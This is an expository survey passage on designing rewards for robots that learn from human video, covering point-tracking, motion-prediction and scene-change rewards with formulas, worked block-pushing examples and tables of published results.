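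Relations can also serve purely as guidance. In *Shaping embodied agent behavior with activity-context priors from egocentric video*, Nagarajan and Grauman (2021) wanted a simulated household robot to learn from people which objects are used together. In 55 hours of kitchen video from body-worn cameras, they counted how often people's hands were using particular objects at the same time. The resulting score, called an activity-context prior, is high for a pan and a stove and low for objects that merely lie in the same drawer.

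The robot receives a small extra reward the first time it operates an object, and the reward is larger if it has already brought compatible objects within half a metre. For example, turning on a tap earns more reward when there is a pan in the sink than when the sink is empty. Each kind of interaction is rewarded only once, so the robot can't collect more reward by repeatedly turning the tap on and off. A separate reward of 10 for completing the actual task still defines the task.

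The prior helped most on tasks with many steps. Compared with the task reward alone, it raised success from 12% to 26% at putting food or a container in the fridge, from 0% to 12% at storing an object in a drawer, and from 35% to 53% at washing an object. It made no difference for throwing something in the bin, where the robot only has to carry one object to one place, and a reward for visiting new objects worked better. Nagarajan and Grauman also tried scores based on which objects appear near each other in still images. These did worse at storing, heating and washing, but better at the fridge task (33%), perhaps because food kept in a fridge often appears beside one in pictures.

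## Rewards for moving tracked points as a person moved them

Points tracked on an object's surface record changes that its bounding box can miss. If a square block makes a quarter turn on the spot, its bounding box is the same before and after, but a point at each corner has moved. Folding a towel shrinks its box whichever corner the person folds over, but tracked points show which corner ended up on top of another. When a microwave's door swings, points on the door travel along arcs while points on the body stay still.

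An object's pose also captures rotation, but only if the object is rigid. In *GENFLOWRL*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore rule out poses for hinged and soft objects, and consider the tracked motion of many points suitable for both.

Using points also avoids having to decide how many degrees of error should count as much as a centimetre. A reward based on pose requires that choice because it adds rotation error to position error. *FlashDexRetarget* (2026), a method for turning recorded hand motions into training data for robot hands, measures how far 128 surface points are from where they should be, and its reward uses the average of the three largest errors. An average over all the points can understate a large error at one end of an object. If a knife has pivoted about the end of its handle, for example, that average would be only about half the error at the tip.

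### Matching the motion in a single video

Guzey, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards*, developed HuDOR, which teaches a four-fingered Allegro hand on a robot arm from one video of a person. The person does the task at the robot's own table while a virtual-reality headset records the positions of their fingertips. The robot starts by replaying those positions. The replay usually fails, even with the object in the same place, because the two hands differ and the headset makes errors. Reinforcement learning then adds a correction to each replayed movement. The fingertip recording is guidance, and the reward comes from the object alone:

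1. A segmentation model receives a text prompt such as "orange card" and marks the object's pixels in the first frame of each video.
2. A point tracker called CoTracker follows N points on the object through the rest of the video.
3. The software averages the points' positions in frame t, which gives a centre cₜ, and computes the shift since the first frame, δₜ = cₜ − c₁.
4. The reward is minus the distance between the robot's shift and the person's shift, rₜ = −‖δₜ(robot) − δₜ(human)‖.

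If the person's block has moved 60 pixels to the right after two seconds and the robot's block has moved 45, the reward at that step is −15. The robot loses reward for lagging behind, as with the edge-by-edge graph cost of Sieb and colleagues. Because each shift is measured from the first frame of its own video, this is the relative displacement metric from the Jabberwocky experiments, and it has the same tendency to move a block past its target.

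The averaging has a practical reason. Point 17 may lie on the card's corner in one video and near its middle in the other, so comparing the tracks one by one gives inconsistent rewards. But the average also discards the rotation that points are supposed to capture. For a task with a music box, Guzey and colleagues therefore added a second quantity,

δ_rot = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ,ₜ − cₜ) × (pᵢ,₁ − c₁),

where pᵢ,ₜ is the position of point i in frame t, and the cross product of two flat vectors is a single signed number. When an object turns by an angle θ in the plane of the image, this quantity is proportional to sin θ. It grows until a quarter turn and then shrinks, so a half turn gives the same value as no turn at all.

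The four tasks were picking up a piece of bread and holding it, sliding a thin card with the thumb and then lifting it, opening the music box, and sliding a sheet of paper to the right. The robot practised each one until its reward stopped improving, for an hour at most, and then made ten attempts from varied starting positions. The comparison methods imitated human demonstrations without practice.

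| Method | Bread | Card | Music box | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 1 demonstration | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3.5 cm |
| Imitation, 30 demonstrations | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4.1 cm |
| Imitation with 3D point clouds | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12 cm |
| HuDOR | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 17.3 cm |

This table mostly measures the value of practice. A fairer test of the reward kept the practice but replaced the point tracks with a comparison of whole images. Comparing images worked about as well as tracking points on the paper task, where the paper fills much of the picture. It failed on the music box task, where the camera had to be close and the difference between a human hand and a robot hand dominated the image. On three of the tasks, HuDOR's reward did 2.1 times as well as common alternatives.

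The robot also had help that was not in the video. The researchers chose which finger movements it could vary during practice, and for the card they let it vary only two directions of thumb movement. Making that choice required knowing a good deal about how to slide a card.

### Keeping the points separate

Shi, Smith and colleagues argue in *Points2Reward* that an average position is too coarse for objects that change shape. In one example, a person picks up the right side of a shirt and folds it in half, and the position of the shirt's centre is a poor measure of whether the fold succeeded. Their method matches points before tracking them. An image network compares small patches in the first frames of the two videos and matches each point on the demonstrator's object to the most similar patch in the robot's scene. The reward at each step is the negative sum of the distances between the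 robot's points and the final positions of their matched points in the demonstration, after a transformation that aligns the two views.

Shi and colleagues used the reward to choose which recordings a robot should imitate, rather than to guide its practice. They collected 100 to 200 demonstrations of each task, about a third of them successful, and trained a real robot on those that scored highest. They compared this with a version of HuDOR that they had strengthened with their own point matching. When the reward treated points separately, the robot folded a towel in 11 of 20 attempts and turned a valve in 8, compared with 3 and 1 when it used HuDOR's average. The gap was smaller, 20 to 14, for opening a drawer, where everything moves in a straight line.

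Tracking points separately had a slight advantage in simulated tasks with doors, drawers and other rigid parts. Shi and colleagues measured how well each reward separated successful from failed episodes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The reward based on separate points averaged 0.70 and the strengthened HuDOR averaged 0.62, though HuDOR did slightly better in two of the four groups of tests. Tracking points separately seems to help mainly when an object folds or turns.

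### Scoring each step against a predicted movement

The rewards above compare the robot with one video, but Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, learn from many videos. For a task such as opening a microwave, they take clips with matching labels from Ego4D and EPIC-Kitchens, two large collections of video from body-worn cameras. Software finds the relevant object in each clip and tracks a 32 × 32 grid of points across the picture. Because the camera moves with the wearer, they subtract the background's average motion from the motion of the object's points.

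They then train a network F to predict where the points will be in the next frame,

Pₜ₊₁ = F(oₜ, Pₜ, t/T),

where oₜ is the image, Pₜ holds the points' current positions, and t/T is the fraction of the video that has passed. After the robot makes an attempt, the software tracks points on the object in the robot's video and asks F at every frame how a person would have moved them next. Each point's score is the cosine of the angle between its predicted movement u and its observed movement v, with negative values set to zero:

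score = max( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), 0 ).

The published formula adds the scores of all the points, but the appendix gives the reward's range as 0 to 1, so the software presumably averages them.

Suppose F predicts that a point on the block will move two pixels to the right, u = (2, 0), but the point moves one pixel right and one up, v = (1, 1). The dot product is 2, the lengths are 2 and √2, and the score is 2/(2√2) ≈ 0.71, which is the cosine of the 45° angle between u and v. A movement straight to the right would score 1, and a movement straight up, straight down or straight back to the left would score 0.

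Dividing by the lengths removes speed from the score, so movements of (10, 10) and (0.1, 0.1) also score 0.71. Tracker jitter can therefore earn reward. The estimated position of a motionless point can wobble by a fraction of a pixel, and if the wobble has no preferred direction, an object nobody has touched scores 1/π, or about 0.32, on average. Pushing the block back and forth would average 0.5 without making progress, because the forward steps score 1 and the backward steps score 0.

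The appendix describes a problem of this kind. Success ended the episode and stopped further reward, so the robot avoided finishing and kept handling the objects. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting 1 from the reward. Every step then scores between −1 and 0, so the robot gets a higher total by finishing early. The fix relies on something outside the reward to recognise success and end the episode.

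The appendix mentions a filter for jitter, which drops frames in which no point moves more than half a pixel, but only for the training videos. There must be some further rule for the robot's videos, since the formula is undefined when a point does not move. In one failed attempt that Verghese and Atkeson plot, the robot missed the microwave's handle, pulled back anyway, and received no reward, whereas random wobble would have earned about a third of the maximum. Jitter may therefore be a small problem in practice when the camera is fixed.

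### Rewarding each step or rewarding closeness to the goal

Most earlier rewards from human video measure how close a scene is to the end of the task. In *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022) trained a model to estimate how much time separates a frame from an image of the goal. A simulated arm learned faster with their rewards than with a reward given only on completion. VIP (Value-Implicit Pre-training), the best-known method of this family, trains an image encoder on human videos and scores a frame by its distance from a goal image in the encoder's representation.

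Verghese and Atkeson describe such methods as learning a value V(oₜ) equal to minus the number of frames left in the video. One of their objections is that pauses distort this value. If someone opening a microwave stops for 20 seconds to answer the phone, every earlier frame in a 30-frame-per-second video is counted as 600 frames further from the goal. A reward for each step would be wrong only during the pause. This overstates the difference between the two approaches a little, because their own network receives t/T, and a pause changes that fraction for every frame in the clip.

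Another objection is that the training videos nearly all show successes. Later frames are therefore treated as better, so a robot that goes through the right motions without moving the object can appear to have almost finished. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, found much the same fault across a broad range of 27 reward models. They tested the models on 1,117 videos of real robots, including pairs chosen to separate a motion from its effect. The models' step-by-step scores followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. Some designs try to correct for this. The progress estimator of Ayalew (2025), in *PROGRESSOR*, lowers its scores for unfamiliar observations while the robot practises.

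Verghese and Atkeson compared their reward with VIP in two simulated kitchen tasks and three real ones. In simulation, each robot started from a policy trained on 20 demonstrations and practised for 300,000 steps. The two rewards did equally well at opening a cabinet, but the motion reward did clearly better at opening a microwave, where it came close to a hand-written reward that used the simulator's exact object positions. The real robot started from 10 demonstrations and practised for 100 episodes, which took 60 to 90 minutes. The table gives average success over three training runs, each with 20 test attempts.

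| Task | Before practice | After practice with VIP | After practice with motion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold cloth | 45% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe counter | 40% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

The robot performed worse after practicing with VIP's reward than before. In one run of the cloth task, it skipped the first corner, moved its gripper straight to the opposite corner and stopped there. The goal image showed the gripper above the folded cloth, and the robot had matched the gripper's position and ignored the cloth. VIP also gave some reward to the attempt in which the robot missed the microwave's handle.

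These results are strong evidence for the motion reward as a whole, but they do not settle whether it is better to reward steps or closeness to the goal, because the two methods also differ in other ways. VIP computes its reward from the whole image, including the robot, while the motion reward uses only points on the object. VIP is also a general model that accepts any goal image, whereas Verghese and Atkeson trained a separate network for each task. The cloth failure in particular seems to have happened because VIP's reward depended on the robot as well as the cloth, and a distance-to-goal reward computed from the cloth alone would not have had that problem.

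The tests by Shi and colleagues support this reading. In a simulated kitchen, VIP separated successes from failures almost perfectly (0.96) when the demonstration came from a robot in the same simulator. When it came from a film of a person, VIP's score fell to 0.19. Their own reward, which also measures closeness to the goal but uses points, fell from 0.94 to 0.41. Both drops partly reflect the change from a simulated scene to a real one, and the human films also lacked depth. Closeness to the goal still worked very well when the two scenes looked alike.

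The same study compared the two principles on identical point tracks, using the distance to the goal as one reward and the reduction in that distance during each step as the other. The distance agreed with the simulators' hand-written rewards as well as the reduction did, or slightly better, over whole episodes, and much better at individual steps. The step-level result is weak evidence because hand-written rewards are often distances to a target themselves. Shi and colleagues also did not train robots by trial and error with either reward.

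To see how the choices differ in the block task, suppose the block starts 30 cm from the mark and F always predicts movement straight towards it. The distances in the table are in centimetres.

| What happens to the block | Sum of cosine scores | Same, minus 1 per step | Average of minus the distance | Total reduction in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 3 cm per step, arrives after 10 | 10 | 0 | −13.5 | 30 |
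| Moves 1.5 cm per step, arrives after 20 | 20 | 0 | −14.25 | 30 |
| Moves 3 cm forward, then 3 cm back, for 10 steps | 5 | −5 | −28.5 | 0 |
| Stays still for 10 steps while the tracker wobbles | 3.2 | −6.8 | −30 | 0 |

The slow push gets a higher unadjusted cosine score than the fast one. After the subtraction, the two would tie if both matched the prediction perfectly. No real push does, so each extra step lowers the score and the faster push scores higher. The back-and-forth movement still scores better than leaving the block alone. It scores zero on the total reduction in distance, because every step back cancels a step forward.

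Rewards based on distance are therefore harder to cheat in this way, but they need a goal position that makes sense in the robot's scene. Shi and colleagues give the example of a video in which a door opens to the right, while the robot's door opens to the left. Matching the final point positions from the video would specify the wrong task. A network that predicts the next movement from the current image can, in principle, account for which way the robot's door is hinged. It could also learn from videos of kitchens that look nothing like the robot's, whereas HuDOR needs a video made at the robot's own table.

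### Generating the motion for the robot to follow

Like HuDOR, GenFlowRL has a full path to follow, but a generative model generates that path for the scene in front of the robot. Yu and colleagues adapted a model built to generate images and video. Given the first camera image, the starting positions of the points and a short description of the task, it generates the points' motion over the next 100 steps. They generated points rather than video because generated video often contains distortions that would mislead the reward.

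The generated points are noisy too, so the method reduces them to the two quantities that HuDOR uses, the shift of the centre and the rotation term. If τ stands for both quantities together, the flow reward is

R_flow = 1 − clip( (τ_robot − τ_generated)² / C, 0, 1 ),

where C sets how quickly the reward falls as the two motions diverge, and the clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. This is one part of a longer reward with four stages:

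- While the gripper approaches the object, the robot earns 0.25 · (1 − tanh(10d)), where d is the distance between them.
- On grasping or touching the object, it earns 0.25.
- After that, it earns 0.25 + 0.75 · R_flow.
- On completing the task, it earns 1.

If distances are in metres, a gripper 10 cm from a mug earns a reward of about 0.06. Once it holds the mug and follows the generated path with R_flow = 0.8, it earns 0.85. The first stage depends on the robot's own position, so the reward is not purely object-centric. For the last stage, someone has to write a success test for each task, such as a range of tilt angles for pouring. Much of the flow's use is in guiding the robot between the grasp and the final success.

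Yu and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated tasks. On five of them, they compared it with Im2Flow2Act, which also follows generated point motion but learns by imitation rather than by practising with a reward. One version of the test used point motion from an expert demonstration, and the other used generated motion.

| Task | Im2Flow2Act, expert motion | GenFlowRL, expert motion | Im2Flow2Act, generated motion | GenFlowRL, generated motion |
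|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put mug in bowl | 100% | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| Pour | 95% | 100% | 85% | 95% |
| Open cabinet | 95% | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| Fold cloth | 90% | 95% | 35% | 80% |
| Pivot peg against wall | 60% | 90% | 45% | 85% |

The gap is widest for the cloth and the peg. In the peg task, the robot must stand a peg up against a wall without grasping it, which is hard if it follows a plan without adjusting. Practice helps the robot recover when the generated motion is wrong. As with HuDOR, part of the gain over an imitation method comes from practice itself, and here the robot also received the hand-written success signal.

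The other five tasks came from Meta-World, a standard set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and all the methods compared on them learned through practice. A reward for success alone was competitive on easy tasks such as closing a door, but did poorly at fitting a tool's square hole over a peg. GenFlowRL also trained more effectively than two rewards that score how well the robot's camera images fit a model of expert videos. This comparison isolates the value of the flow better than the table does, because it includes a success-only reward.

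The method tolerated fairly large errors in the generated motion. When Yu and colleagues added random noise and moved the end of the path by 20 pixels or more in a 480-pixel image, success fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, depending on the task. Using 32 or 64 points instead of 128 made little difference.

The evidence that GenFlowRL can learn from people is weaker. All 12,000 training episodes came from simulation, where the demonstrators were a floating sphere and two robot arms. Yu and colleagues trained no policy on a real arm and only checked the reward there. They filmed five human demonstrations of each of four tasks and played back matching robot movements, and the reward rose steadily. This shows that a good attempt scores well, but the check included no failed attempts, so it cannot show that bad ones score poorly.

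### When the tracker loses the points

*RoboTrack* (Shao, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tests point trackers on 307 real videos of robots and people handling objects, in which people labeled 2,522 points. Of these points, 57% were hidden at least once. Each tracker receives a single score out of 100 for how accurately it locates points and how well it detects when a point is hidden. A version of CoTracker3, the tracker that Verghese and Atkeson use, scored 61.8, and the best existing tracker scored 63.9. Additional training on simulated robot videos raised the best score to 66.0. Trackers often lost a point, such as the tip of a knife, after the gripper covered it only briefly.

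Shao and colleagues also tested how this affects a robot when tracked points guide its movements directly, with no reward involved. The robot had to draw liquid from one vial and release it into another. It succeeded in all ten trials with a clear view and in seven of ten when a sheet of paper temporarily covered part of the scene. In one failure, the paper hid a vial completely, and after it was removed the tracked points stayed on the table beside the vial, so the pipette missed. Tracked points still worked better than aiming at the centre of a segmentation mask, which succeeded in seven trials with a clear view and only one with the paper, partly because covering half an object shifts the mask's centre into the visible half.

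Tracking errors can cause failures in policies that take tracked points as input. According to *H2RBench* (2026), a comparison of methods for learning from human video, CoTracker keeps outputting positions for an object that has disappeared into a container, and policies that rely on those positions almost never place the next object. A wrong match in the first frame also persists for the whole episode. In *GuidedAttention* (2026), adding random 8-pixel errors to the tracked points in 320-pixel-wide images cut success by about 30 percentage points, although CoTracker worked well through brief occlusions in that study's tasks.

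Random errors of that kind should affect a reward less when it averages many points. If 128 points each have an independent error of 8 pixels, their average is off by about 0.7 pixels. Averaging does not help when all the points slip off the object together, as they did beside the vial, because HuDOR's reward would then measure the motion of a patch of table.

Symmetric objects cause a different problem. When a plain round cup spins on its axis, its image hardly changes, so a tracker has nothing to follow. The measurements here come from pose tracking, where the system in *Robust 6-DoF Object Pose Tracking with Built-In Recovery under Occlusions* (2026) did worst on a patternless, rotationally symmetric mug, though it still outperformed the competing systems on that mug.

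Flat images also hide movement towards the camera. Shi and colleagues found that the two-dimensional version of their reward worked poorly for a microwave whose door opened straight towards the camera, because the points barely moved in the image. Yu and colleagues expect the same weakness with twisting motions such as unscrewing a lid. Adding depth measurements largely solved the microwave problem, but depth cameras can misread some objects. *O³Afford* (2025), a study of how robots bring one object into contact with another, reports false depth readings from very shiny objects and from dark ones that reflect too little light back to the sensor.

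## Rewards for change in the scene, without a list of objects

Graphs and tracked points work only after a person or a detector has picked out the objects that matter, which is awkward for jobs such as wiping up a spill. A scene-change reward doesn't need a list of objects because it compares images of the whole surroundings, either from before and after the robot acts or from the end of the robot's attempt and the end of the person's. For the block task, φ(s) would be the picture of the table with the arm left out, and nobody would have to tell the software that it contains a block.

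### Why the arm has to come out of the picture

Leaving the arm out matters more than it may seem. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thyself*, studied robots that plan with images. The robot receives a goal image with the objects where they should end up. A prediction model forecasts the picture that each candidate series of actions would produce, and the planner picks the series whose forecast is closest to the goal. The usual measure of closeness is the pixel cost,

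C = ‖ô − o_g‖²,

where ô is the forecast image and o_g the goal image. As with the graph cost of Sieb and colleagues, minus C could serve as a reward.

Hu and colleagues replaced this with a robot-aware cost, which has one term for the robot and one for the world:

C = λ‖r̂ − r_g‖ + ‖ô_w − o_w,g‖.

Here r is the robot's own configuration, such as the position of its gripper, and the subscript w marks an image without the robot's pixels. Software finds those pixels by drawing the arm's outline from its joint sensors, its known shape and the camera's position. When λ = 0, the reward depends only on the robot's surroundings.

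To test the cost function in isolation, the researchers gave the planner a simulator's exact physics instead of a learned prediction model. Each of the 100 tasks had a goal image, without the robot, that showed one of three objects 10 cm from its starting place. The robot had five actions to move the object to within 1 cm of the goal. It succeeded in 95% of the tasks with the robot-aware cost and 16% with the pixel cost. With the pixel cost, the planner chose actions that moved the arm out of the scene instead of moving the object.

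Suppose, for example, that the arm covers 600 pixels and the block 40, and that every pixel that differs from the goal image adds 1 to the cost. A block in the wrong place then adds 80 to the cost, because 40 pixels show a block that should not be there and 40 pixels at the mark show bare table instead of the block.

| Final picture | Pixel cost | Cost without the robot's pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Arm in view, block untouched | 680 | 80 |
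| Arm in view, block on the mark | 600 | 0 |
| Arm out of view, block untouched | 80 | 80 |
| Arm covering the block at its starting place | 640 | 40 |

Doing the task lowers the pixel cost by 80, while leaving lowers it by 600. Pushing the block and then leaving would reduce both measures to zero, but it takes more steps. Putting the robot into the goal image doesn't solve the problem, because the planner then tends to match the arm's position and ignore the objects. Similarly, VIP's reward led a robot to match its gripper's position over an unfolded cloth.

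The pixel cost did better on the robot that had supplied the training data. With it, the robot pushed the block successfully in 86 of 100 trials, against 92 with the full robot-aware system. Success there meant coming within 5 cm of the goal, which is easier, but Hu and colleagues don't explain why the gap was so much smaller. On a real Franka arm that was new to the prediction model, changing only the cost, from pixel to robot-aware, raised successful pushes from 0 to 22 out of 30. When the goals were photographs of a person's finished push, with the person's pixels marked by hand, the robot reached all five with the robot-aware cost and none with the pixel cost.

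The last row of the table shows a loophole created by ignoring the arm. The gripper halves the cost by hiding the misplaced block, and an arm that covered both the block and the mark would bring it to 0. Hu and colleagues foresaw the problem but did not run into it, because their planner searched well enough to find the real solution. A second camera makes hiding harder. It raised success in simulated pick-and-place from 8 to 14 out of 20, although better views of the grasp may explain some of the improvement.

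Removing the robot also doesn't fix the other fault of pixel costs: large things count for more than small ones, so a shifted tablecloth would outweigh the block.

### Comparing a person's clip with a robot's

Bahl, Gupta and Pathak (2022), in *Human-to-Robot Imitation in the Wild*, applied the idea of rewarding scene change to whole videos. Their premise is that an agent's effect on its environment matters more than how the agent moved. Their system, WHIRL, learns from videos of a person doing a household task in front of the robot.

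WHIRL first extracts a rough plan from the person's hand: where it touches the object, where it goes, how the wrist turns and when the grip closes. The robot tries variations on this plan. Software then erases the person from one video and the robot from the other, filling the gaps with background from other frames. A network trained to recognise actions turns each cleaned clip into an embedding, and the cost of an attempt is

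‖Φ(V) − Φ(R)‖,

where V is the person's video, R is the robot's, and Φ stands for the erasing and the embedding together. The ten attempts with the lowest cost become training data for the task policy, and the robot tries again.

A separate exploration policy learns from the attempts that changed the scene most. Its score is

c = max over i, j of ‖Φ_f(Rᵢ) − Φ_f(Rⱼ)‖,

the largest difference between any two frames i and j of the robot's own video, where Φ_f is the same kind of embedding for single frames. The person's video does not appear in this formula. Opening the wrong drawer can score as well as opening the right one, and opening a drawer and shutting it again scores at least as well as leaving it open. The exploration policy exists to stop the robot from getting stuck near a faulty plan.

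Bahl and colleagues ran WHIRL on 20 real tasks with a mobile robot, including folding a shirt, turning on a tap and cleaning a whiteboard. They measured two tasks in the most detail, opening and closing drawers and doors.

| Version | Drawer | Door |
|---|---|---|
| The person's plan, before any practice | 43% | 40% |
| Practice, bodies left in the videos | 47% | 53% |
| Practice, no exploration policy | 60% | 73% |
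| Full system | 83% | 92% |

With the bodies left in, practice hardly helped on the drawer. The researchers suspect that the embedding then depended mostly on who was in the picture, so the system selected the wrong attempts. This comparison supports their premise well for doors and drawers, where the person watching cares only whether they end up open or shut. It provides little evidence about tasks where the movement itself matters.

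The cost also ranked attempts sensibly. On average it was highest when the robot never touched the drawer, lower when it opened the wrong drawer or stopped partway, and much lower when it succeeded. Even for successes, the average cost stayed well above zero, which suggests that the measure is quite noisy. In a new part of the kitchen, with a different camera angle, success on the door task rose only from 20% to about 57%.

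*Ag2Manip* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) borrowed the erasing step to train an image encoder on kitchen videos with the people removed. Its reward measures how much closer the scene is to a goal image than it was at the start. Across 24 simulated tasks, the full system succeeded 78.7% of the time, compared with 18.5% for the best alternative. Much of this success came from a simplified way of controlling the robot. Without it, the system still succeeded 43.5% of the time, compared with 11.1% for R3M, an encoder trained on the same videos with the people left in, although the reward formula differed too. Every version failed all nine attempts at pressing a button. A pressed button looks almost the same as an unpressed one, so the reward had very little change to measure.

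### Rewarding rare changes

WHIRL's exploration score favours large changes. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, argue for rare ones. Their method, C-BET (Change-Based Exploration Transfer), gives an agent with no task the reward

r = 1 / (N(s′) + N(c)),

where s′ is the state the agent has just reached, c is the change from the previous state, and N counts how often each has occurred. If the agent enters a square for the 40th time by a kind of step it has taken 160 times, it earns 1/200. The first time it picks up a key, and so reaches a new state through a new change, it earns 1/2.

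The researchers use a small grid world with a key and a door to show the problem with rewarding only the size of a change. The observation codes each square as a number, 5 for the key and 10 for the agent. Walking moves the larger number, so it brings more reward than picking up the key. The same problem arises when the robot's arm fills the camera image. C-BET solves it without a mask, because walking is common and soon brings almost no reward.

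Counts only grow, so every reward would eventually shrink toward zero. To prevent this, C-BET resets the counts at random moments. Resetting them at the start of each episode would make the first states look new every time, so the agent could keep repeating the same loop for reward.

Parisi and colleagues trained an exploration policy in three grid worlds and then used it in ten, seven of them new. For each new task, the agent combined the frozen exploration policy with a task policy learned from the task's own reward. This agent was already inclined to pick up keys and open doors, and it did better than agents trained with four other exploration rewards. It was also the only one to solve the hardest maze that any of them solved. In a realistic simulator of indoor spaces, the policy learned in one apartment visited more than twice as many places in unfamiliar rooms as the alternatives. The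 agent there could only walk and turn, so that result is about covering ground, not affecting objects.

### Any change, rare change and demonstrated change

Three quantities are easy to confuse here, because all of them go by names like "environment change" or "impact". For the block task they could be

- any change: ‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖, the difference between the robot's last scene and its first;
- rare change: 1 / (N(s′) + N(c)), as in C-BET;
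- demonstrated change: −‖Δφ_robot − Δφ_person‖, where Δφ is the last scene minus the first.

For example, suppose φ holds the positions of the block and a nearby cup in centimetres. The person pushed the block 30 cm to the mark and did not move the cup.

| What the robot does | Any change | Rare change, 1st time and 100th | Demonstrated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the block 30 cm onto the mark | 30 | 0.5, then 0.005 | 0 |
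| Pushes the block 30 cm the opposite way | 30 | 0.5, then 0.005 | −60 |
| Knocks the cup 50 cm to one side | 50 | 0.5, then 0.005 | −58 |
| Nothing | 0 | Soon close to 0 | −30 |

A reward for any change is highest when the robot knocks the cup, and a reward for rare change is highest for whatever the robot has done least. Only the reward for the demonstrated change ranks the right push first. If the person had knocked the cup instead, only the last column would be different. The other two rewards don't use the film, so they cannot specify what the person wants.

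Rewarding any change, or only rare change, is useful as guidance because a robot that never touches anything will not stumble on the task. *ALAN* (2023) describes real robots that explore by seeking change, using a measure designed to ignore the robot's own position and respond to moving objects. *Affordances from Human Videos as a Versatile Representation for Robotics* (2023) separates the measure that guides exploration from the measure of reaching a goal. When the robot had no task, it favoured attempts that moved objects more. The researchers counted how often it happened to reach a goal image it had never received, which was 3 to 10 times as often as with the alternatives. When the robot was given a goal image, attempts were instead measured by their visual difference from that image, with smaller differences being better.

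The two aims can also conflict. Parisi and colleagues note that harmful objects in an environment may attract an exploring agent because disturbing them has unusual effects. They suggest letting the influence of exploration fade when exploration does not fit the task.

When nobody lists the objects, the change to reproduce includes accidents in the demonstration, such as a wrinkle the person's sleeve left in the tablecloth. But a list can also leave out an object that matters. The −58 in the table depends on the cup being in φ, and a reward on the block alone would miss the side effect on the cup.

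### Newer rewards that compare two images

In recent work, large models trained on many tasks do the comparing. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a vision-language model on about 3,400 hours of video from robots, simulators and people wearing cameras. It receives a description of the task, images of the start and the goal, and a "before" and an "after" image. Its output is a signed number called a hop. If Φ is progress from 0 to 1, then

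hop = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / (1 − Φ_before) for a step forward,

hop = (Φ_after − Φ_before) / Φ_before for a step back.

A forward hop is the block's progress divided by the distance remaining, and a backward hop is the distance lost divided by the distance already covered, with a minus sign. If the block is halfway to the mark and moves to three quarters, the hop is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If it instead slips back from halfway to one quarter, the hop is −0.25/0.5 = −0.5. This scaling keeps the running total between 0 and 1 however many hops the software adds up. After adapting the model to a new task with one demonstration, Tan and colleagues raised a real robot's success rate from near zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, which took about an hour.

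The goal image and the task description tie the score to a particular change, unlike rewards for any change or for rare change. But the model does not remove the robot from the pictures, so it has to learn from its training data which differences between two pictures matter.

*Dream2Reward* instead predicts what should change next. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, trained a model on successful demonstrations by people and robots to predict how the image's features will have changed half a second later. If v is the predicted change and u the observed one, the reward is

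r = m·cos(u, v) − 0.3(1 − m),

where m is the shorter of the two changes divided by the longer. This resembles the motion reward of Verghese and Atkeson, but the cosine can be negative and the size counts. If the features changed in proportion to the block's movement, a full step backwards would score −1 and cancel a step forwards, where the earlier reward gave 0. A block that moved in the right direction but only a tenth as far as predicted would score 0.1 − 0.27 = −0.17, so tracker-like jitter would no longer pay.

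Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on 400 recordings of real robots. *Dream2Reward* gave a random success a higher score than a random failure 95% of the time, compared with 41% for *Robo-Dopamine* and 50% for guessing. The test is easier than it looks because 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from a trained policy. A method could therefore do well partly by detecting whether a person or a policy controlled the robot.

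Training robots with the rewards is a more direct test. In simulation, a robot learned to close a drawer and a microwave almost perfectly with *Dream2Reward* and learned neither task with *Robo-Dopamine*. On the microwave task, the policies that *Robo-Dopamine* scored highest succeeded 0.5% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues used a single camera and describe no adaptation to the task, whereas the 95% that Tan and colleagues report came after adaptation. *Dream2Reward* uses features of the whole image and does not remove the robot, so the arm's movement contributes to both u and v.

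Liang and colleagues tested how well such models detect setbacks from one second to the next. With one camera, a newer version of *Robo-Dopamine* caught 52% of the setbacks, but only 16% of the setbacks it reported were real. With several cameras, these figures rose to 57% and 22%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model that compared pairs of images, had the best overall score with one camera. It caught 36% of the setbacks, and 33% of the setbacks it reported were real.

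General-purpose models noticed dropped objects fairly well but hardly reacted when a robot put an object in the wrong place. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like progress unless one checks the instruction. In some comparisons, models also gave credit for the action itself. The three best general-purpose models reported progress more often when the robot had gone through a step without achieving it than when nothing had happened.

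*TimeRewarder* (2025) learns from videos to predict how far apart in time two frames are and uses that distance as a reward. The paper acknowledges trouble with tasks that involve frequent back-and-forth motion. Wiping is one such task, because the cloth keeps returning to earlier positions and only the shrinking stain shows that time has passed.

### Changes the robot did not cause

A before-and-after comparison measures what changed but not what caused the change. If the sun comes out and a shadow falls over 300 pixels of the table, the robot-aware cost in the earlier example rises by up to 300, which is nearly four times its value when the block is left in the wrong place.

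How much harm a shadow does depends on how the reward is used. A shadow that falls regardless of the robot's actions affects good and bad attempts alike, so over many attempts it mostly adds noise to a demonstrated-change reward. It does more harm when a method keeps only its highest-scoring attempts. WHIRL's exploration policy, for example, learns from the videos with the most change, and these could include a useless attempt during which a cloud passed. The arm's own shadow is harder to average out because it moves with the arm. A mask drawn from the arm's shape does not cover this shadow, so a planner could still lower its cost by moving the shadow out of view.

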